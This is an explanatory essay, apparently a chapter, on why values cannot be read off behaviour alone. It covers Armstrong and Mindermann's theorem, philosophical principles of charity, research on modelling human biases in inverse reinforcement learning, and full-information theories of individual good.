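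Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It knows how often each one works and how the results vary with blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who are taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. To see the difficulty, imagine five equally common types of patient:

1. Two of the types have that blood pressure anyway. Treatment B works for both of them, and A works for only one. This gives B an advantage of one type in five, or 0.2.
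2. The other three types normally have a different blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the treatments work for them when the drug changes it.
3. If the system believes that A would work for all three and B for none, B's overall advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.
4. If it believes the reverse, B's advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Everything we have seen the system do is compatible with either belief, and with many in between. B's advantage could therefore be negative or positive, so we can't rule out either treatment. The data narrow the advantage's possible range, which would otherwise be −1 to 1, but not enough to predict the choice.

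Observing the system in more varied settings would narrow the range. If we had also seen it work in a hospital where patients already took the drug, we could say which treatment it would choose. The range widens if the system's beliefs about familiar patients are only roughly correct. In one calculation that allowed for small errors, Bellot and colleagues found that B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. If the system knows that something about blood pressure will be different, but we don't know what it believes the change is, its past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

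All these results assume that we know what the system is trying to achieve. But it might have learned to pursue something that usually accompanies patients' recovery, rather than recovery itself. We can still set some limits on what it will do if we know how closely the two are related. If we know nothing about that relation, the system's estimate of B's advantage could again be anywhere from −1 to 1, however long we have watched it treat patients.

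## Why behaviour alone fits many sets of values

Suppose we knew what the man with the petrol would do in every possible situation, so that we could predict him perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we still couldn't work out what he values unless we already knew something about how his values lead him to act.

### Any values will do

In symbols, the man's planner turns his reward function into his policy:

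p(R) = π

We know the policy π and want to find the reward function R, but we don't know the planner p. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what one of them is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. With that planner, the man would behave the same way whether he loved gin, hated it or had a passion for collecting stamps.

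Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. If we double all of somebody's scores, the ranking of their options stays the same, so it doesn't matter that we can't tell the difference. And if several reward functions explain what an optimal agent does in one environment, we can try to narrow them down by watching it in others. But here we already know what the man would do in every environment, so watching him further wouldn't help.

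Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a bit loose, because what a person values is itself a fact about that person. But the person's behaviour doesn't determine this fact without further assumptions.

It is therefore hard to know how to help him. The regret of a course of action is how much worse it is for him than the best one available. According to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half of the largest regret anyone could cause.

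For example, suppose we have to serve the man either gin or water, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The worst we could do is serve a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1, which is a regret of 2. We risk that if we always serve gin. If we toss a coin, our expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other policy has a better worst case. Helpers therefore can't guarantee to do better without assuming something about what people want, such as that most prefer gin to petrol. That assumption may well be true, so helpers won't necessarily do badly in practice.

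### Three odd explanations

The theorem isn't very alarming on its own, because a planner that turns a passion for stamps into drinking gin is absurd. Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this rule doesn't help here. They describe three explanations that are simple, fit any behaviour perfectly, and are clearly wrong about people:

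| Explanation | Score of what he does | Score of anything else he could do | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indifferent man | 0 | 0 | He follows a fixed policy and ignores the scores |
| The greedy man | 1 | 0 | He takes whatever scores highest right now |
| The contrary man | −1 | 0 | He takes whatever scores lowest right now |

The indifferent man values nothing. He buys the tonic, slices a lemon and pours the drink, but he wouldn't mind if none of this happened.

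The greedy man thinks each of his acts is good in itself, and he isn't pouring for the taste or any other result. Pouring from the bottle scores 1 if he hasn't smelled it, and putting it down scores 1 if he has.

The contrary man thinks that whatever he does is the worst thing he could have done, and he does it for that reason.

The indifferent man and the greedy man never make a mistake by their own standards, while the contrary man makes one every time he acts. A helper who believed the greedy explanation would therefore help the man pour the petrol. A helper who believed the contrary explanation would treat everything he did as a mistake, and so would take away his dinner as well as the petrol.

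### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out in full. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation that fits the man's behaviour, including the true one. It consists of a planner and a reward function.
2. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", gives us his behaviour.
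3. A few more lines turn his behaviour into any of the three odd explanations. For the greedy man, the program gives an act a score of 1 if it is what the policy would do, and otherwise 0.
4. So each odd explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation that fits.
5. The true explanation is probably a good deal longer, because it also has to show which of his acts are mistakes, and how bad they are.

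We can also reverse the true explanation. Suppose the man likes gin, hates petrol, and mostly pursues what he likes. We change the sign of every score, so that petrol scores high and gin scores low, and then change the planner so that it handles low scores as it used to handle high ones. The reversed man behaves exactly as before, and describing him takes only a few extra symbols. Engineers rely on the same equivalence when they minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a high score means that the man thinks something good or bad.

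Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which wanting to win and wanting to lose both seem natural explanations of the same action. Alice has a very strong hand at poker. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks she will probably win, given the cards. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and thinks he has the winning pair, given how he is behaving. We could learn more by watching her when she knows what Bob is holding, but we would still be relying on assumptions about how people pursue what they want. We could also examine whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but to do this with a human being, we would have to know what her brain states represent.

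The argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true explanation and everything else takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions in steps 2 and 3 be short. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this requirement, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

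Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent explanation does well, because it takes about as long as generating the behaviour itself. Requiring simple values doesn't rule out the indifferent man, who has the simplest possible ones, and requiring a simple planner doesn't rule out the greedy man, whose planner is simple. We could require the planner and the values to be about equally complex, but someone who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest could meet that requirement.

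The fifth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They can't state it exactly because by a "reasonable" explanation they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has written those judgements down in full. Their supporting example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's decisions. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Anyone who explains this as a bias has to state how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The odd explanations contain no such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so it seems we can't tell from behaviour alone which acts are mistakes.

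A referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper first objected that this assumption was strong and unjustified, but found their response convincing. The referee also thought that the regret theorem added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved, and that the simplicity result was the important one.

The argument still has a gap, because a complicated explanation can be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. If the man acts as he does because he likes gin and has some false beliefs, then a program containing that taste and those beliefs might be shorter than any other program that produces his behaviour. The odd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to generate the behaviour before they can use it. Even a small difference in length could matter a great deal. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit makes an explanation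 half as likely, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely.

This objection shows that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't proved that the simplest explanation is wrong, but it doesn't give us much reason to trust that explanation. A different programming language could easily add or remove ten bits. And the shortest program for a human brain may not divide neatly into values and a planner, in which case somebody would have to decide which parts count as values.

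Physicists also have rival theories that no observation could tell apart, but it matters less to them. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory on which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Our predictions are the same whether or not we believe in the angels. But if a man drinks a lot of coffee, it makes a practical difference whether he values it or would rather give it up but can't wake up without it. A comment under the post adds the example of heroin. Someone who tried it would probably go on to want it, so an observer could conclude that everybody values heroin and that people who have never tried it are making a mistake.

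Even if we know roughly what the planner is like, we may not be able to recover the values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents whose preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, as people's seem to. They found that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to show which policy would be best for it.

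*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents who are still learning how to get what they want. If we know only that such an agent's choices become nearly optimal on average over time, we can infer which action it prefers in each situation and nothing more. For instance, if a newcomer settles on one café, we learn which she likes best, but not how she ranks the others. We can learn more if we assume noisy rationality, as we did with the cake and the fruit. But the paper points out that this assumption doesn't really fit people with limited abilities, because to follow the formula perfectly they would have to know exactly how good each option was.

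### What the guise of the good excludes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as an error or a value, and that we can't get these from observation. They think people must already share some of them, because we often agree about what somebody wants and where that person is going wrong.

The guise of the good seems a natural candidate, since it is a claim about how people's values relate to what they do. We can test it against the three odd explanations using only the definitions.

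The thesis rules out the indifferent man, because he pours his drink on purpose without seeing any good in it. Changing all his scores from 0 to 1 wouldn't make him fit the thesis. He would then see good in pouring the drink, and his behaviour would stay the same. But the thesis requires the good he sees to play a part in his pouring it, and it would play none because his planner ignores the scores.

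The proof that any values fit any behaviour used a planner that ignores the scores, so the thesis blocks that proof. But the proof is easy to repair with a planner that produces the man's behaviour from one particular set of scores and different behaviour from every other set. This planner does respond to his values, though in a contrived way. So even under the thesis, he could rank his options in almost any order, as long as he sees some good in the ones he takes.

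The thesis also excludes the contrary man, who chooses each act only because it is the worst. A weak-willed person can also do what she thinks is worst overall, but the thesis allows for this if something about the act looks good to her. The contrary man is like the thorough devil that Velleman wanted, except that he chooses the worst even in everyday acts such as brushing his teeth.

For the same reason, the thesis rules out the reversed version of the true explanation. If people are drawn to what looks good to them, the scores that attract them must be the high ones. The thesis can have exceptions and still rule this version out. Someone who thinks that Augustine really did steal pears for the sake of being wicked can still reject an explanation on which everybody always acts this way.

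The thesis doesn't exclude the greedy man, though, because he sees good in everything he does. He always does what he thinks best, so he fits even the strong version of the thesis, and he fits it better than real people, who sometimes act against their better judgement. An observer who looked for the explanation that best fitted the strong version would therefore prefer the greedy explanation to the true one.

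This is another form of the triviality objection. If "good" can apply to anything, then anything a person does fits the thesis. To exclude the greedy man, we need a substantive limit on what people can see as good. Anscombe would ask him what is good about pouring from this bottle. He could answer only that it is pouring from this bottle, which is no better than wanting a saucer of mud for no reason. If he had to see a familiar form of good in his act, such as pleasure or health, the greedy explanation would fail.

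But we can't get a list of the forms of good from his behaviour, because the greedy explanation fits all of it. Even if we had the list, we couldn't tell from it whether he likes gin or petrol, because he would like either one as something pleasant.

### Charity

Donald Davidson thought that we have to use our own view of what is good when we interpret somebody. In *Mental Events*, he wrote that we try to find a theory that makes the person consistent and, by our own standards, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". This is Davidson's principle of charity.

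Davidson thought of charity as a requirement for understanding people, not only as a kindness. We can make sense of a person's mistake only if they are right about a great deal else. We can say that the man is wrong about what is in the bottle because he seems to be right about bottles, glasses and tonic. If we supposed he was wrong about all of these too, it would be hard to say what he was mistaken about.

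Charity won't always give a single answer. If the man is pouring petrol, we can suppose that he has a false belief or that he wants to drink petrol, and each explanation is uncharitable in one respect. Davidson accepted that many theories of a person might strike an acceptable balance, and that there might be no objective grounds for choosing between them.

Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, divides Davidson's charity into two principles. Coherence requires a person's attitudes to fit together reasonably well. Correspondence requires us to interpret people as responding to the world much as we would. Coherence doesn't exclude the greedy man, whose values and actions agree perfectly. Davidson points out in *Expressing Evaluations* that decision theory restricts how a rational person's preferences fit together, but not any particular preference. We need correspondence to exclude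 the greedy man, because we don't pour drinks for the sake of pouring them and so shouldn't assume that he does.

Even with both principles, charity only partly settles what someone values. Lillehammer argues that it requires people to share only fairly basic values. One man can prefer ice cream and another pickled eels, and communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. Lillehammer thinks that even the man who wants a saucer of mud might be intelligible if the rest of his attitudes made sense. So charity gives us good grounds to reject an explanation that makes all of someone's values strange, but weaker grounds to deny that an otherwise ordinary man likes the taste of petrol.

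Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how these facts determine what he believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out by saying that Karl does whatever has the highest expected value for him. The greedy man easily meets this condition. Another of Lewis's principles, charity, is that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to.

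Lewis's version of charity makes more allowance for mistakes. We should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. If the bottle has a gin label, we would have thought it contained gin. So ascribing this false belief to the man is not uncharitable, and we no longer have to weigh it against a taste for petrol.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that we should interpret a person using the scheme that works best for people in general. He compared the person to a faulty pocket calculator. A circuit state that means a number is in memory in every other calculator of that model means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. This is a good reason to reject an explanation made up to fit one person, but not to reject the greedy explanation, which we could give of everyone at once.

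Lewis was confident that the constraints are enough to settle what Karl believes and wants, except in some cases where no interpretation fits perfectly and we have to compromise. If someone proved that two different interpretations met every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann don't refute this, because they show only what happens without a constraint like charity. But Lewis calls his view a credo, and he gives no argument that the missing constraints exist.

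One objection to charity is that the interpreter projects her own values onto other people. Suppose a woman goes without food from dawn to dusk for a month. An interpreter who sees no value in religion may decide that the woman wants to lose weight or please her parents. A religious interpreter may see devotion in the same behaviour. If one of them is wrong about what is worth wanting, charity will lead that interpreter to misread anyone who is right.

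Lewis anticipated this objection. He agreed that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair point, since an interpreter has to start from some view of what is worth wanting and can't reasonably start from one she thinks false. But it doesn't show that her view is a good guide to what somebody else wants.

Lewis's allowance for training is a better answer. The interpreter asks what she would value if she had grown up in the woman's family, which she can do without believing in God. But she may not know the answer. Lewis admitted that we can't work out from common sense exactly how training affects people's basic values. He suggested that in that case we leave these effects out of the principle and not apply it too strictly. So an interpreter with no religion knows that she should make some allowance for a religious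 upbringing, but not how much.

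## Modelling human error, and the cost of a wrong model

Anyone who infers values from behaviour has to decide which mistakes people make and how large they are. The woman who picked cake over fruit on 73 evenings out of 100 shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that cake gives her pleasure worth 3 tonight and harm worth 4 later, perhaps from a bad night's sleep, while fruit is worth 0. Suppose also that she has a present bias, so when she decides, she counts later effects at half their value.

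At dinner, cake therefore looks worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her, and with a noise scale of 1 she picks it about 73% of the time. An observer whose model leaves out present bias will infer that cake is worth 1 unit more to her than fruit. But if we count the harm in full, cake is worth 3 − 4 = −1, which is 1 unit less than fruit. An observer who tried to help her might stock her fridge with cake and make her worse off.

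The observer's model fits her choices perfectly, so watching her for another hundred evenings wouldn't expose the mistake, but asking her to choose a day ahead might. Both the pleasure and the harm would then lie in the future, so she would halve both and value cake at 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. She would choose it only about 38% of the time, much as the office workers in Amsterdam chose fewer unhealthy snacks when they chose in advance.

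The observer now has two records that disagree, and has to decide which one reflects her values. It is a normative assumption, though a natural one, that the choice she made in advance reflects them and the one she made at dinner is distorted. Somebody could argue instead that she appreciates cake properly only when it is in front of her. If she often regrets the cake, the assumption seems more plausible, but then we are also assuming that her regret is a better guide than her appetite.

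### Adding known biases

The most direct remedy is to put the biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a model of present bias. One version divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 now, worth 100 to her, to $110 tomorrow, worth 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about 3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth about 3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum and changes her mind when day 30 arrives.

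People may or may not foresee that they will give in to temptation. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Economists call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated.

Evans and colleagues inferred preferences by running a model of planning backwards, as in the food-truck work, but included different kinds of discounting among the possible explanations of a route. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two days and took the long route to the café on another. A model without present bias implies that this person prefers doughnuts and went to the café by chance. The new model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation.

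When the researchers showed the same three days to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café. This is barely a majority, so it is weak evidence that people ordinarily reason this way. Like the food-truck experiments, the result shows only what people infer, not whether they are right.

A richer model also allows more explanations for each choice. If Beth's long route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain routes like these, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common answers than temptation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the method also assumes a person's way of choosing stays the same over time, which would not be true of a woman who gave up cake after enough bad nights.

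### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

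Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn from the data how people plan. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this is impossible without some assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program has already been told what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly optimally.

They tested this on simulated people, who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, overcautious or easily tempted, and half of them also chose noisily. A neural network learned from 8,000 demonstrations how a person planned, and the researchers worked backwards through the network to the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward somebody would collect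 by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Assumption about how people plan | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| They always choose the best action | 67% |
| They are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned, with the rewards known in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a nearly optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning how people plan worked better than making a wrong assumption about it, but the network's imprecision reduced the reward it recovered. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact model of perfect planning recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning, and recommended combining learning with what we already know about biases. Better networks should reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove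 the need for assumptions.

The program in the bottom row, which made neither assumption, had no way to distinguish somebody who seeks rewards from somebody who avoids them. Yet it predicted behaviour better than any other version. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a nearly optimal planner. So accurate predictions are not good evidence that a program has found the right values.

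### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that people's mistakes can make their values easier rather than harder to infer, provided the observer understands the mistakes.

In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer considers four possible sets of preferences, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whatever her preferences, so the observer learns almost nothing, and the probability it gives the true preferences stays at about 25%. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if she doesn't much mind going slowly, but tries to overtake and leaves the road if she cares a lot about speed. Watching this driver raises that probability to about 50%.

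The woman's evenings with fruit were informative in a similar way. Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of them, at least at some strengths, the irrational behaviour revealed more about a person's rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did.

This advantage depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. Similarly, the observer of the cake eater began with no opinion and ended up confident in a wrong one.

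Fortunately, it was often enough to know what kind of bias a person had without knowing exactly how strong it was. The cake example shows how this can happen. Suppose we know that the pleasure is worth 3, and infer the harm from the fact that cake looks worth 1 at dinner. The answer depends on how much weight we think she gives to later harm:

| Assumed weight on later harm | Inferred harm | Inferred total |
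|---|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 2 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 4 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | −2 |

An observer who assumes 0.6 or 0.4 correctly infers that cake is bad for her overall, but misjudges how bad. An observer who assumes 0.8 still wrongly infers that cake is good for her overall, though the error is smaller than if the observer assumed no present bias.

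Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows real people's true rewards. If researchers asked people for their rewards, or inferred them from choices, they would need to make assumptions about the biases they were trying to study.

### How much error a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the Oxford researchers Skalse and Abate (2023) work out mathematically which errors the standard models can tolerate. They imagine an observer who has unlimited data but whose model differs from how the person really chooses (misspecification), and ask when the inferred rewards will still be good enough. They use two standards. The weaker requires the inferred rewards to give the same best policies as the true ones, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

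| Model of the person | Errors under which the best policies are still right | Errors under which the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality: she always chooses a best action | None | None; the ranking isn't guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise scale |
| Maximum entropy: she also values randomness | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

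The optimality model assumes that whatever a person does is best, so it leaves no room for error. If she makes a mistake, the observer infers rewards that would make the mistake the right choice. Even if she is optimal, her behaviour shows only which option she ranks first, not how she ranks the rest.

Noisy rationality does much better. The result for the noise scale is reassuring, because we couldn't work out the noise scale from the woman's record. But this requires a person to choose the best option more often than any other, and the cake eater chooses the worse option 73% of the time, judged by the full total.

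All the conditions in the table assume that the observer knows the person's discount factor and the dynamics, which are the probabilities of each action's outcomes. If the observer is wrong about either, none of the three models is guaranteed to find even the best policies.

To see why the discount factor matters, take somebody without present bias who multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.9. Her choices tonight depend only on the pleasure minus 0.9 times the harm. Here are four people for whom this comes to 1, so they all pick cake 73% of the time:

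| Pleasure tonight | Harm tomorrow | Total with a discount factor of 0.9 | Total with a discount factor of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 91 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 901 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

An observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer a total of 1 for all of them. For the last person, the true total, calculated with the observer's own discount factor, is −9. An error of about 1% in the discount factor would therefore lead the observer to recommend cake to somebody who should avoid it.

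Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with the dynamics with a walk on slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to take you straight right, diagonally to one side, or diagonally to the other. Suppose Ann gains 3 from going straight right and nothing from either diagonal, while Bob loses 3 from going straight right and gains 3 from either diagonal. On slippery ground, each gains 1 on average by trying to go right, so they may behave identically. On firm ground, Ann would gain 3 from the same step and Bob would lose 3. An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is firm could therefore conclude that Bob loves walking to the right.

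*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred rewards will be less than 0.5 away from the true ones. On this scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means that they have little to do with each other. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had presumed that such a small error would do little damage.

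A slight difference between a person's behaviour and the model's predictions can be even worse. Somebody who picks cake 501 times in 1,000 behaves almost exactly like somebody who picks it 499 times, but they have opposite preferences. For noisy rationality and maximum entropy, Skalse and Abate could not rule out any distance below 1. Excluding reward functions with small numbers, to leave out people who barely care, doesn't solve the problem, because the person with 901 and 1,000 in the last table is also nearly indifferent.

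These are largely worst-case results. A model can fail the test because of a single pair of reward functions, even if it would work well for almost everyone. Few people get 901 units of pleasure from a slice of cake and 1,000 units of harm the next day, and an observer who could rule such people out might be able to prove something more encouraging. But large pleasures and harms that nearly cancel are more plausible for heavy drinkers, who are among the people we would most want to understand correctly.

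### Do better models help?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference, but their proof needs a person who behaves oddly at exactly the moments the observer sees. They then show that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant times the gap between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts. Under those conditions, a more accurate model lowers the upper limit on the error.

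The main condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. This is true of many ordinary choices, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. They also assume that only one set of rewards fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. They also object that two reward functions can be close by Hong's measure but rank policies in opposite orders.

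The cake tables suggest why the two groups reach such different conclusions. When we knew the pleasure was worth 3, only one value for the harm fitted her choices, and the error shrank steadily as our estimate of her present bias improved. When both the pleasure and the harm were unknown, countless pairs of values fitted, and a tiny error in the discount factor could change the answer completely. So a better model of human error is most useful to an observer who already knows something about what the person values.

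Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. A program inferred the landing pad's position from how each person flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a model trained to imitate the players. The inferred position became more accurate as they used more of the imitation model, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred position.

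This is encouraging evidence from real people, but the task was easy. The program had to find a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer. They also improved the model by moving it directly towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas psychologists who add one bias to a model can't be sure they are moving it in the right direction.

Some of the most important biases may also be the hardest to detect. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook certain things on the road, and tried to work out from their driving what each one overlooked. It was easier to detect a tendency to ignore traffic cones, where the penalty for hitting one was 10 points, than a tendency to ignore parked cars, where it was 100. The drivers paid more attention to whatever mattered for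 their plans, so even those inclined to ignore parked cars usually noticed them.

The most recent evidence from people concerns how far ahead they plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The standard method assumes that people take the whole future into account, whereas theirs allows for limited foresight that varies with the situation. On episodes set aside for testing, their method correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method.

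The estimates of foresight were also related to how anxious or impulsive people said they were, which suggests the new model captured something real about them. But the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement came mainly from a better account of how people plan. Nobody knows what the pedestrians and drivers valued, so we can't tell whether either method inferred their values correctly.

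## From what people take to be good to what is good

Suppose an observer overcame all these problems and knew exactly what a miser takes to be good. The miser has plenty of money, lives in one cold room, and thinks nothing is better than watching his savings grow. He isn't afraid of poverty, and he has no false beliefs about interest rates or how long he will live. A helper could move his money to an account that pays more. But if hoarding is worth very little, it isn't obvious why anyone should help him do it better.

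### Why give people what they want?

If desires aim at the good, the miser's desire is something like an opinion about what is worth having, and a helper can treat it as evidence of what is good for him. He probably knows whether he likes porridge, because he has eaten a lot of it, but he may be a poor judge of friendship if he has never had a friend. On this view, wanting to hoard money doesn't make hoarding good for him, and the helper can give the miser's opinion less weight when there is good evidence against it.

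Hausman takes a similar view of preferences in economics. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he thinks that satisfying people's preferences usually makes them better off, because their preferences rest partly on reasonable beliefs about what will do them good. But he denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

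If a desire is only a disposition to act, it isn't an opinion about value, so it can't be mistaken about value. Satisfying it then matters, if at all, because the person has the desire or enjoys satisfying it. Merely having the desire doesn't seem to be enough, as Quinn's man with the radios suggests. Heathwood discusses a similar case from Derek Parfit, in which somebody gives you an addictive drug. Every morning you strongly want another dose, and you always take one. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. You satisfy an extra desire every day for the rest of your life, but you don't seem any better off.

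Heathwood's solution is to count only genuine attractions, whether or not they would survive better information. So if money really delights the miser, more of it is good for him. Anyone who thinks he is wasting his life will find this too permissive, though his delight surely does him some good.

### Four ways to correct a desire

Many philosophers take a position between these two. They hold that what is good for people depends on what they would desire if they knew more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, shows the appeal of this view with examples. He would no longer want to drink what is in his glass if he learned that it was poison, and he would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

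*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes a procedure that Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person collects the facts that could affect a particular desire, using logic, the science of the day and publicly available evidence. He then pictures these facts vividly and repeatedly, without anyone telling him what is worth wanting. If he still has the desire afterwards, it is rational, and Brandt proposed that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire in this sense.

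Peter Railton's procedure uses an imaginary adviser. In an essay of 1986, Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, observes that what he wants often reflects ignorance or confusion, so the fact that he wants something does not make it part of his good. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* quotes his remedy, which has three steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, and give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Call the result A+.
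2. Don't ask A+ what he wants for himself.
3. Ask him what he would want A to want, if he were in A's actual position.

The second step is needed because A+ and A have different needs. A may badly need a doctor's opinion, but A+ doesn't, because he already knows what is wrong with him. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because he doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

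The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their true ones. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought society should satisfy true preferences, apart from antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed a procedure for the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. A friend who simply handed him box A would not be helping. Yudkowsky wanted a future superintelligent machine to apply the same thought on a larger scale:

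1. Model each person's mind.
2. Work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. Measure how unpredictable the answer is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the people concerned.
4. Act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and require more agreement for making specific things happen than for preventing them.
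5. Stop if the answers are too chaotic.

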